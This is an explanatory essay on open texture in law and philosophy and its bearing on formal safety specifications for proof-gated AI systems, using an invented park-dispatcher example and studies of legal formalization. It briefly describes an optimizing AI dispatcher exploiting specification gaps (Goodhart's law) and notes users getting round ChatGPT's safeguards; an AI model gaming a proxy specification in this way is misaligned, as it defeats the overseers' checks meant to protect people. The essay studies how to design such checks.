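# Open Texture and Unanticipated Cases in Formal AI Safety Specifications

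## The no-vehicles rule and AI systems that need a proof to act

Open texture is the possibility, which always remains, that a word's meaning does not settle whether the word applies to a case nobody had considered. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, in an argument about how people check ordinary statements of fact. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought it into the theory of law, and his example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park has become the standard illustration.

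Computer scientists now write similar rules for AI systems. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable. In the most demanding designs, the system is proof-gated, meaning it carries out an action only if a checking program, the verifier, accepts a proof that the action satisfies the specification. Like legislators, the people who write the specification choose its terms in advance, and the system will eventually encounter something they did not anticipate.

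### Waismann's cat

Waismann belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists best known for the doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. By 1945 he had turned against a crude form of that doctrine, and he used the example of a cat in his argument. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) quote the passage in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. Someone says that there is a cat next door, goes to look, and finds one that they can pat and get to purr. Waismann asks whether, if the creature later grew to a gigantic size or revived after death, it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

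More observation would not answer that question. The speaker could know everything about the creature and still be unable to answer it, because the people who use the word "cat" never settled what to call such a thing. Shapiro and Roberts define a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object a such that nothing in the established use of P or in the non-linguistic facts determines whether P holds of a. They warn against relying too heavily on the talk of verification in Waismann's example. Ben-Yami (2025), who traces the idea back to Wittgenstein, objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The distinction matters when building a machine, because a better sensor can show what an object is like but cannot supply a missing convention for naming it.

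Waismann thought that even a careful definition could not close the gap, and used gold as his example. Its spectrum seems to define gold with complete precision, but a substance might look like gold and pass every chemical test for gold, yet emit a new sort of radiation. Waismann agreed that such things do not happen, but argued that the possibility is enough to show the gap remains. People define gold to distinguish it from the things they need to tell it from, such as other metals. The definition doesn't settle cases that differ in other ways, so it always stays open to correction.

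Many philosophers since Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke would dispute this example. They hold that a word like "gold" names whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, and that science will discover which things do. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that people also sort things for purposes other than science. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Shapiro and Roberts find it intuitively right that words for artefacts, such as "car" or "table", have open texture. "Vehicle" is also a word for artefacts. Science will not discover an underlying nature of vehicles, so the reply about gold is little help to someone writing a rule about them.

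The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example, "mother", better shows how gaps in a word's meaning usually arise. For most of history, the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child, so nobody needed to say which role made her its mother. Then reproductive technology allowed different women to fill the two roles, and established usage did not settle which one was the mother. Speakers can repair such a gap by deciding the new case one way, letting the word take on two senses, or coining a term such as "gestational mother". Shapiro and Roberts add that some open texture can remain after the repair.

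Waismann made an exception for logical and mathematical concepts. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, quotes a 1946 paper in which Waismann wrote that these concepts lack open texture. An inductive definition, for example, completely fixes what a natural number is. Some statements about numbers may still be impossible to verify case by case, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the difficulty lies in the checking, since the meanings of "even" and "prime" are fully fixed. Turning "vehicle" into a formula moves it from open vocabulary towards this closed kind, and it is not clear what happens to its openness in the process.

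### Hart's park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a legal rule against taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asks whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. A general word must have a core of standard cases where nobody doubts that it applies, or people could not use it to communicate. The core is surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others.

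Somebody has to decide cases in the penumbra, and Hart argues that deduction alone cannot settle them. In a plain case, the reasoning is that no vehicle may enter the park, this thing is a vehicle, and so this thing may not enter. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but logic cannot establish the second premise, which is the only one in dispute when the thing is a roller skate. "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars", Hart writes, and he considers this classification the heart of a judge's work.

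Hart also describes a judge who tries to avoid choosing. The judge thinks of an ordinary car, picks three of its features (normally used on land, able to carry a person, able to propel itself) and treats them as necessary and sufficient for being a vehicle in every context. This judge must ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles and the aeroplane. These results follow logically from the three features, but the judge picked those features arbitrarily, without considering the social consequences.

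Hart (1961) uses the phrase "open texture" three years later in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, where he asks whether better drafting could remove the penumbra. Guides to interpretation cannot remove it, he argues, because they are general rules in general words that also need interpreting. He adds that we should not want a rule so detailed that it settles every case in advance. Rule-makers, in his view, have two handicaps, which he calls relative ignorance of fact and relative indeterminacy of aim.

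Ignorance of fact is the more familiar of the two. If the world had a finite number of features, and people knew all of them and all the ways they could combine, legislators could provide for each combination, but they are not in that position.

Indeterminacy of aim is easier to miss. A council that bans vehicles from a park has cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and has decided that peace in the park is worth excluding them. It never considered whether peace is worth more than the pleasure of children who want to drive electric toy cars. A full description of the toy car would not settle that question. Someone has to weigh the competing interests, and doing so will make the council's aim more definite.

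A legislature can freeze the meaning of its words in advance instead of waiting for unanticipated cases to arise. Hart grants that this makes the law more predictable, though it also settles future issues "in the dark". He thought this was sometimes acceptable, because people need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official, and because in some fields little is lost. Few circumstances change anyone's view of killing, so a flat prohibition with a short list of exceptions works well there. Circumstances vary enormously in negligence cases, so the law requires "reasonable care" and lets courts decide what that means.

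Scholars dispute whether Hart and Waismann were describing the same thing. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that they were not, and blames the translation. Waismann's German phrase was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, and the English version leaves out the concepts. Ogleznev notes that Hart's fringe cases are objects people already know, while Waismann's are barely imaginable. The distinction is real, but it matters less to someone drafting a rule than to a philosopher of language, because a familiar object like a roller skate can cause as much trouble as a cat that comes back to life if nobody considered it when choosing the words.

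### The stolen aeroplane

In October 1926 a pilot named A. J. Lacey stole a Waco aeroplane from a field in Ottawa, Illinois, and flew it to Guymon, Oklahoma. According to the prosecution's evidence, William McBoyle, who ran an airport at Galena, Illinois, had induced Lacey to steal it and had altered the serial number. McBoyle denied this. The National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919 made it a federal crime to transport a stolen motor vehicle across state lines, and defined the term to include automobiles, automobile trucks, automobile wagons, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle received three years in prison and a fine of $2,000.

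On appeal, the defence argued that an aeroplane is not a vehicle. The Tenth Circuit rejected this argument in *McBoyle v. United States* (1930). The judges consulted dictionaries and found that the Latin *vehiculum* could mean a ship as well as a carriage. They reasoned that an aeroplane propels itself and carries passengers and freight, so it serves the same general purpose as a truck. They also argued that Congress had already listed all the known self-propelled machines for use on land, so the closing phrase had to cover something more. On their reading, it also covered motorboats.

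The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes accepted that "vehicle" could mean a conveyance on land, water or air, and noted that Congress had extended the word to the air in the Tariff Act of 1922 but expressly excluded aircraft in that of 1930. But he reasoned that in everyday speech the word suggests something that moves on land, and that people deserve fair warning of a crime in language they will understand. He would not extend the Act to aeroplanes just because a similar policy seemed to apply, or on the speculation that Congress would have used broader words if it had thought of them.

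Nobody in the case disagreed about what an aeroplane was or did. Congress had defined its term, but the definition used the word "vehicle", and it was unclear whether that word covered aeroplanes. Aeroplanes were well known in 1919, as the Supreme Court observed, yet nobody had mentioned them in the committee reports or the debates. The deciding consideration was about criminal punishment, not the dictionary meaning of "vehicle". In a statute about insurance, the same word might well have been read to include aeroplanes. Hart, who cites the case, allows that a judge who gives a criminal statute its ordinary meaning for reasons of fairness is following a social policy, even where the decision looks mechanical.

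### Ambiguity, vagueness and bad results

Other defects in rules resemble open texture but need different remedies. One is ambiguity, where a word has two or more established meanings. A notice forbidding bats in a sports hall could mean animals or cricket equipment, but the person who put it up can say which they meant. By contrast, as far as the record shows, the members of Congress who passed the 1919 Act had not considered aeroplanes.

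Words such as "heap", "pink" and "tall" are vague by degree, and a lawmaker can draw a line on the scale. Shapiro and Roberts suggest agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres, and a council worried about "heavy" loads on its paths could name a weight. Waismann held that more accurate rules remedy vagueness but not open texture, which he described as something like the possibility of vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts explain that people know how to sharpen "tall", but with open texture they do not know where the indeterminacy will come from. They do not address whether open texture is still a kind of vagueness in some wide sense of the word, and the answer makes little difference.

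A rule can also clearly apply and still give a bad result. If an ambulance drives into the park to reach someone with a heart attack, people who want to let it in agree that it is a vehicle, but they want an exception or appeal to the rule's purpose. (Lon Fuller, Hart's critic, proposed the harder case of a military truck that citizens mount in the park as a war memorial.) Drafting can turn a doubtful case into one like this. Under the three-feature definition that Hart's judge adopts, the electric toy car is clearly a vehicle, so the rule bans it, perhaps wrongly.

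### Proof before action

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour. They think testing is not enough because it can miss faults. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. The designs have three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and provides a certificate that others can audit. The guarantee may be a proof or, where nobody can find one, something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

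Engineers need a world model, a description of what happens after the system produces an output, because most of the things worth forbidding happen outside the computer. Without one, they can prove which outputs follow from which inputs, but they can't prove that no output will lead to an injury. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to err on the side of including too many possibilities.

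The world model will still be wrong some of the time, and a simple calculation shows how this weakens the guarantee. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a policy satisfies the specification for n steps. The policy should then satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, this bound is about 37 percent, so guarantees over many steps need very accurate models. The calculation takes the specification as given. It accounts for wrong predictions about what will happen, but not for cases where everyone predicts the outcome correctly and disagrees about whether a term in the specification applies to it.

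Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague predicate, with edge cases in which people dispute whether anyone has been harmed. They rank specifications on a scale from no specification to a complete encoding of what humans might want. They also advise designers to assume that a system will face unprecedented situations, since powerful AI is likely to create some itself.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, took up this approach in 2024. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI tasked with understanding the real-world consequences of an autonomous AI agent and keeping that agent within agreed specifications. Advanced AI models would do most of the work. Some would build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and write the safety criteria in its terms.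 Others would search for proofs, which a formally verified checker would accept or reject. The acting network would be trained so that proofs about it were feasible. Teams of humans would audit the world model, because the certification depends on it. Dalrymple acknowledged scepticism about the programme, starting with the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world.

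The programme has since changed course. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part that would have paid a team to train specialised models. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose models had outpaced expectations and would probably acquire many of the needed skills by default. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million set aside for that training to tools for modelling and proof, and Ammann judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow to be less likely than before. Cybersecurity comes first among the applications. As of early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £59 million in backing for the programme and eight new projects, sharing £22 million, on proofs for production software and hardware. ARIA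 dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, but the first round will run to completion. The programme ends at the close of 2027.

Ammann still describes certified controllers for physical systems, which come with a monitor and a backup, but the work has moved toward software, where terms are easier to define. A proof about a cryptographic library concerns objects that programmers defined, which are similar to the mathematical concepts that Waismann exempted from open texture. A proof about a power station or a park needs words for things in the world, and making proofs easier to produce does not make those words easier to choose. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

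### The dispatcher and the walking robot

In an invented example, a city council forbids vehicles in the central park. The city also runs an AI dispatcher that sends out delivery carts, cleaning machines and other equipment, and a route through the park would often save time. The engineers make the dispatcher proof-gated, which means it may route a machine x through the park only if the verifier accepts a proof of ¬vehicle(x), the statement that x is not a vehicle.

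For that the verifier needs a predicate, a formal term that the specification treats as true or false of each object. The engineers think of cars, vans and motorcycles, and write:

vehicle(x) means that x has a motor and x has at least two wheels.

This works well for a year or two. A delivery van has a motor and four wheels, so there is no proof that it is not a vehicle, and the dispatcher sends it round by the road. A handcart has wheels but no motor, so it goes through on a two-line proof. A bicycle goes through for the same reason, which settles one of Hart's doubtful cases. Electric toy cars and powered wheelchairs have to stay out. Somebody will certainly object to that, but it is clear how the rule applies.

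Then a supplier delivers a cargo robot that weighs 300 kilograms, walks on four motorised legs and carries parcels on its back. Neither the councillors who passed the rule nor the engineers who wrote the definition had pictured such a machine. It is like a van in that it is heavy and powered, hauls freight, and could break a child's foot, but in other ways it is more like a pack mule or a porter with a large load. The council has weighed peace in the park against the use of cars, but not against deliveries by walking robots.

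One morning, the quickest delivery route runs along the park's main path, and the dispatcher submits a proof that the robot is not a vehicle. Should the robot enter the park, and how much can the proof help decide that?

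## Turning an ordinary word into a formal term

The verifier correctly accepts the dispatcher's proof. The definition requires a vehicle to have at least two wheels, and the cargo robot has none, so ¬vehicle(robot) follows. When the engineers wrote the definition, they unknowingly decided the robot's case along with the van's and the bicycle's, although they had never pictured a walking machine.

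### What the engineers did

Writing the definition took several decisions, and only one of them looked like a decision about the word "vehicle". The engineers began by choosing a domain, the set of things that x can stand for. They used the city's equipment inventory, so a robot with a handcart strapped to its back is one object or two, depending on how the inventory lists it. Then they picked some basic terms that they would not define any further: motor(x), which is true or false, and wheels(x), which is a whole number. After that they wrote the definition itself:

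vehicle(x) ↔ motor(x) ∧ wheels(x) ≥ 2

The double arrow means "if and only if", so anything that fails the conditions on motor and wheels is not a vehicle. With a one-way arrow from those conditions to vehicle(x), the formula would only have identified some things that are vehicles, and the verifier could never have proved that anything is not one. Finally, somebody had to supply the values of motor(x) and wheels(x) for each real machine, from a supplier's data sheet or a camera at the depot, a step called grounding.

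For every x in the domain, vehicle(x) is now either true or false, even if x is a machine nobody has invented yet. By Shapiro and Roberts's test, the formal term has no open texture, because the definition and the facts about x always settle whether it applies. But the doubt about the ordinary word remains. Some of it now lies in the choice of definition, and a simple count shows how much.

Suppose the engineers describe each machine by four yes-or-no features: whether it has a motor, has at least two wheels, weighs more than 100 kilograms, and carries freight. A definition of "vehicle" must classify each of the 16 possible combinations as a vehicle or not, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible definitions. The engineers feel sure about vans, cars, motorcycles, handcarts and bicycles. Cars and motorcycles share a combination, so these familiar cases settle four of the 16 classifications and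 leave 2¹², or 4,096, definitions that get all of them right. The robot (motor, no wheels, heavy, carries freight) has a combination that none of the familiar cases shares, so exactly half of the 4,096 definitions make it a vehicle. Most of the 4,096 are silly, and a sensible drafter would choose a short one, but a definition's length has nothing to do with whether it keeps the park peaceful.

The remaining doubt is about the basic terms, such as "wheel" and "motor", which are also ordinary words for artefacts. If the supplier fits small rollers to the robot's feet for use on smooth floors, it is unclear whether wheels(robot) is 0 or 4. The engineers could define a wheel as a disc that turns on an axle and bears weight, but somebody would then have to decide what counts as a disc and as bearing weight. At some point the definitions stop, and a person or a sensor has to enter a value.

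Formalizing a word moves its open texture out of the logic and into the choice of definition and the grounding. The verifier checks neither, because it only determines what follows from the formula and values it is given.

### Mathematical words that used to be open

Defining a word mathematically may not remove its open texture. Waismann thought mathematical concepts were closed, but Shapiro (2025) argues in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* that some had open texture for a long time. Even Waismann's own example, a triangle given by its three sides, becomes doubtful in a curved space where it is unclear what counts as a straight line.

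Shapiro's main case is "polyhedron", and he takes its history from a classroom dialogue by the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Leonhard Euler had noticed that if you count a polyhedron's vertices, subtract its edges and add its faces, you get 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher in the dialogue offers a proof. The teacher imagines that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. The teacher then draws lines until every face is a triangle, and takes lines away until a single triangle is left. After the face is cut out, none of these steps changes the total. For one triangle the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

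A student then asks about a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has the vertices, edges and faces of two cubes, so the formula gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 rather than 2. Euclid had proved theorems about polyhedra two thousand years before Euler, but no definition in use settled whether such a solid was a polyhedron. Some of the students call it a monster and refuse to count it. Others restrict the theorem to simple convex solids, or accept the hollow cube and look for a more general theorem that covers it. On Shapiro's account, earlier usage did not make any of these answers correct, so mathematicians had to decide, and they did not all make the same choice.

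"Computable" has a similar history. In the early 1930s it was not settled whether a function counts as computable if working out its value for small inputs would take more particles than the universe contains. It was also unsettled how to treat functions that have no value for some inputs. On the modern definition, an algorithm for such a function may run forever on those inputs. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that a proper algorithm should indicate that there is no value. Shapiro thinks the older notion left both views open, and that the modern definition prevailed because it was fruitful.

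These examples show that Waismann's view needs correcting, but they fit the account of the dispatcher's formula well. "Polyhedron" was open while mathematicians used it informally, and it appears to be closed now that they have defined it. A definition closes a term whether or not its subject is mathematical. The story also supports using formal proof. Each counterexample violates an assumption that the teacher never stated, such as that the solid can be stretched flat once a face is removed. A verifier would have rejected the argument until somebody wrote that assumption down.

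The city's task differs from the mathematicians' in two ways that make it harder. Mathematicians could choose the definition of "polyhedron" that led to the best theorems, but a definition of "vehicle" that makes for elegant proofs may still admit the wrong machines. The city also has to ground its term in the physical world, for example by recognizing vehicles in camera images taken in the rain, which mathematicians don't have to do for polyhedra.

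### Eight levels of specification

A drafter can also leave more of the work to people or trained models. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if carried out successfully. The right-hand column below applies each level to "harm", the word they call vague.

| Level | Specification | What happens to "harm" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody states what counts as harm. |
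| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | The judges apply the ordinary word, which stays as open as it was. |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | The word stays in the text, and the AI applies a reading that nobody can inspect. |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The drafter replaces it with something narrower, such as a minimum distance from people. |
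| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks for some human concepts | harm(x) is a formal symbol, and training determines what it picks out. |
| 5 | Many small parts, which AI writes and humans audit | An AI proposes how to break the concept up, and auditors accept or reject each piece. |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | The drafters have to produce a full definition themselves. |
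| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Every case already has an answer, including cases nobody has thought of. |

The dispatcher's formula belongs at level 3. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write such specifications, for example to guarantee that a robot avoids collisions. These specifications work by leaving out the word "harm". In automated medical research, one might limit the danger of any pathogen that the system's molecules could make. It is hard to write such a rule for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The drafter could forbid only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

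Level 7 assumes that rule-makers have neither of the handicaps Hart attributed to them. The council has never weighed peace in the park against deliveries by walking robots, so it has not yet made a decision that anyone could encode.

A narrow substitute is also a proxy, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm closely in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises against it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If the city trains its dispatcher to cut delivery times, and the only constraint is ¬vehicle(x), training will favour whatever machines satisfy the formula, perhaps including a heavy motorised barrow with one wheel. The system is then in effect searching for unanticipated cases, so they no longer turn up at random.

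One remedy is a conservative predicate, a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The city could admit only machines without motors, which would keep out the robot and the barrow. It would also keep out powered wheelchairs, and the drafters would still be deciding cases they had not considered, though more of their errors would be on the cautious side. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could generate cases that two candidate specifications classify differently. Many pairs of definitions differ on the cargo robot, and learning of it early would have helped the council, though it would still have to decide which definition was right.

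### What happened when people tried it

Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), who encoded an Australian statute, describe how researchers have come to treat turning law into computer code as interpretation. People who did this work had long treated it as literal translation. The experimental evidence, mostly from small studies, also supports the interpretive view.

In the most substantial project, Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company to formalize the parts of the German road traffic act that apply to highway driving. Developers need traffic rules in a form a machine can check because a United Nations regulation requires automated lane-keeping systems to obey the rules of the country they drive in. The team's account appears in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating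 Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022). They found more than 160 relevant rules and formalized 111 of them; most of the others defined terms. The rules needed over 600 terms. The team assumed that a car's sensors could recognize half of these directly, and defined the other half by formulas.

Fewer than 60 terms, less than a tenth of the total, could not be completely defined, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. But a rule is complete only if every term in it is completely defined, so only 62 percent of the formalized rules were complete.

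One such rule requires drivers to keep, "generally", enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic, and no list of these would be complete. The team therefore gave the word two formal versions. The software certifies compliance only if all vehicles outside a convoy keep a safe distance. It reports a violation only if vehicles outside a convoy are too close and the speed is above 10 metres per second. If two cars that are not in a convoy drive too close together at 5 metres per second, the software reports neither compliance nor violation. This is a good way to keep something like Hart's penumbra in a formal system, although its boundaries are exact and the drafters chose the threshold of 10 metres per second.

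The team included "vehicle" among the terms it assumed a car could observe. Westhofen and colleagues use the term to show how such an assumption can fail. An engineer may train the vision system only on images of wheeled vehicles, while the lawyer believes that a vehicle need not have wheels. They conclude that the system's reading of traffic rules cannot perfectly match the legal reading.

A speed limit might look easier, since applying it only means comparing two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which was presented at Stanford (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). They asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a 55 mph speed limit (Beyer, *Can We Harness AI?*, 2023), using speeds that a car's sensor had recorded on an hour-long commute. Speeding is a strict liability offence (Practical Ethics,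 *Strict-ish liability?*), so the programmers did not have to judge anybody's reasons.

The programmers still had to decide what counts as one offence. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains that each reading above the limit could be a separate offence, or a run of consecutive readings could be a single one, and a longer run might or might not be more serious. If a car stayed above the limit for ten minutes and the sensor took a reading every second, one program would issue a single ticket and another would issue 600, even though the two programmers would agree about every speed in the log. Police officers with speed guns take isolated readings, so they had never needed to answer this question.

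In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams the same piece of the United States Bankruptcy Code and up to five hours to build an advice tool from it. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The text lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support, and money owed for education unless repaying it would impose "undue hardship". Courts agree that each type of debt must be considered separately, but only two of the 15 tools did this correctly, one from each kind of team.

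Courts use two competing tests for "undue hardship". None of the nine teams without a lawyer noticed that the phrase was ambiguous. Six of them repeated it to the user as a question, two borrowed a definition from an unrelated part of the law, and one left it out, so its tool treated all student debt as impossible to cancel. Five of the six mixed teams found the courts' tests, but made them more definite by reading them strictly, which disadvantaged people in debt. The participants were students working for a few hours, in conditions closer to a hackathon than to a large software company. With more time and experience they would probably have got the list of debts right, but they still would not have known what "undue hardship" means, because the courts have left part of that to each judge.

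People with legal training can also write different formal rules from the same law. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) had three legally trained coders separately translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act into a logic of obligations and exceptions. In the first week, the coders shared on average about 4 percent of their basic terms and none of their rules. Before the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms. The overlap then rose to 58 percent for terms but only 1 percent for rules. Much of the difference was in spelling and layout, and after the researchers corrected for that, 85 percent of the terms and 39 percent of the rules matched.

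There were only three coders, they worked on different provisions each week, and rules that look different can be logically equivalent. But some of the differences had legal consequences. For example, one coder treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. A later paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), reports that a new method significantly improved on the results of an earlier experiment.

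Perhaps drafters could at least find the troublesome words in advance. In *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024), Guitton and colleagues tested whether lawyers agree on which words those are. They use "open texture" broadly, to include ordinary ambiguity, vagueness and contested ideas such as justice. In the main experiment, 20 law students, grouped in pairs, marked the open-textured words in passages from four European legal texts, including the General Data Protection Regulation. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The average was 0.24 when the students worked independently. In a second round, after each student had reviewed their partner's list, it rose to 0.7, which is high and is the paper's headline result.

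The gap between those figures suggests that people can readily accept that a word is open once somebody points it out, but often fail to notice it themselves. Even full agreement would only show which words need care, since people who agree that "justice" is open-textured may still disagree about what is just. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025) have proposed using language models to flag such words, which would make long texts less work to review.

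Some words seem clear until an odd case turns up, and neither lawyers nor models can be relied on to flag them. In Switzerland, a driver unbuckled and rebuckled the seat belt while stopped at a red light, and the Federal Supreme Court ruled that this had happened "while driving".

### Heydari and Leowald's two kinds of guarantee

Heydari and Leowald (2026) are less pessimistic about open texture. In *Closing the Loop*, they propose a legal AI in which a language model translates statutes and precedents into a formal language, and a small checking program accepts or rejects the result. They argue that much of the law consists of "bound determinations", such as tax computations and filing deadlines, which leave no room for competing readings. Under the German Civil Code, for example, a period triggered by an event starts on the following day. If it would end on 31 February, it ends on the last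 day of February, and a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. For rules like these, the checker can prove that the answer follows from the formalized law.

For open-textured questions, Heydari and Leowald offer the weaker guarantee that the argument covers every required step in a valid order. Their example is a test from *United States v. Lopez* for whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on interstate commerce. The test has five factors, including whether the activity is economic in nature. In the formal version, each factor takes one of three values (supports, opposes or neutral), and the model must give a written reason for each. The checker rejects an argument that skips a factor, but Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that it cannot verify whether the values are right.

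The city could use this design for its park. Before accepting any conclusion about the robot, the verifier would require an entry for its weight, speed, noise and danger to children, each with a reason. That would improve on the two-wheel formula, which contained a judgement that nobody could see. An official who disagreed with the outcome could find the entry to dispute. But a proof-gated system acts on what the verifier accepts, and this verifier would accept a complete and well-ordered argument for letting in a dangerous machine.

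It is hard to say how much of the law is bound. The German project gives Heydari and Leowald some support, since 62 percent of its formalized rules were complete, although that figure depends on treating words such as "vehicle" as observable. Using word lists, Guitton and colleagues flagged between 60 and 66 percent of clauses as containing at least one open-textured word, but they had picked laws in which they expected to find many. Heydari and Leowald add that the boundary moves, because each court decision on a doubtful case makes similar cases easier to decide. Even the clearest rules need grounding, though. Calculating a deadline that runs from the delivery of a letter is simple arithmetic, but someone may first have to decide whether leaving the letter with a neighbour counts as delivery.

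The result also depends on the translation into formal language, and the published figures on translation measure different things. Heydari and Leowald cite a study by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which GPT-4.1, given a few examples, translated French tax law into Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. The output was syntactically valid 88.8 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and current models should do better. But syntactic validity only means that the code obeys the grammar of the language, so even the two-wheel definition of "vehicle" counts as valid.

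A second figure comes closer to measuring meaning. Bayless and colleagues, working outside law, had language models produce several formal versions of a text and used logic to check whether the versions were equivalent. They reached 99 percent soundness, which means that the system very rarely approved something it should have rejected. Comparing versions catches careless errors well, but it is less useful when every version rests on the same assumption. Translators who think only of cars and vans may all agree that vehicles have wheels. Kant and colleagues had more mixed results on questions about what a contract covers. Models that wrote logic with guidance beat ordinary prompting, but models that wrote it without guidance often did worse than ordinary prompting.

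Nobody has a comparable figure for faithfulness to an open-textured law, and it isn't obvious how to get one. Scoring requires a correct answer to compare with, and Witt and colleagues' three legally trained coders produced matching rules less than half the time, even after the tidying. Heydari and Leowald accept that a formalization may encode the wrong rule, in which case the checker will verify a wrong conclusion. They reply that systems without a checker can misread the law just as easily and also make reasoning mistakes, though they have not yet tested their design against other legal AI systems. Their reply is fair to someone choosing between two legal assistants, but less reassuring to someone who lets a machine act because a proof exists.

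They propose to narrow the gap with tests. Some would come from worked examples in legal commentaries, which are cases somebody has already considered. Others would come from software that generates hundreds of thousands of inputs and tests every condition in the code as both true and false. Such software would soon produce an object with a motor and no wheels from the dispatcher's definition. An alert engineer might then think of a machine that walks and ask the council about it. The software would never produce an object with legs, because the definition has no term for them.

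## What the logic returns for a case it does not cover

Next, the city buys a delivery drone. It has a motor, but the manufacturer's data sheet doesn't list a wheel count, so the clerk who adds the drone to the equipment inventory leaves that field blank. The cargo robot had a wheel count of zero, whereas the drone has no recorded count. The verifier needs that number to apply the two-wheel definition, but it must still return a result when the dispatcher wants to fly a parcel along the park's main path.

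Every formal language has some convention for cases its rules do not cover. Its designers often choose that convention for convenience, for example to keep proofs short or to reduce the data a program needs. They choose it long before anybody uses the language to write a rule about a park, but it can determine whether the drone is allowed in.

### Rules that nothing triggers

In classical logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If A is false, the whole sentence is true whatever B is, and logicians call it vacuously true. Suppose the city adds a rule that vehicles on the main path must give way to pedestrians:

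for every x on the path, vehicle(x) → gives_way(x)

The robot is not a vehicle under the definition, so a path full of robots would satisfy the rule even if they knocked people over.

Hardware engineers ran into this problem in the 1990s. They used model checkers, programs that explore every state a chip design can reach and test whether a formula holds. A typical formula requires that every request eventually be acknowledged. If a design error prevents any request from occurring, the formula passes. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that typically 20 percent of formulas were trivially true in this way during the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's environment.

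Their remedy was to test whether each part of a formula makes any difference. In the park rule, the software would replace "gives way" with "false", which turns the rule into a claim that there are no vehicles on the path. If that also passes, the original rule never applied to anything. Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that Amazon Web Services uses at scale, has a related check. Its validator warns the drafter if a rule would be false for every kind of request, and so useless, or true for every kind, and so too broad (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*).

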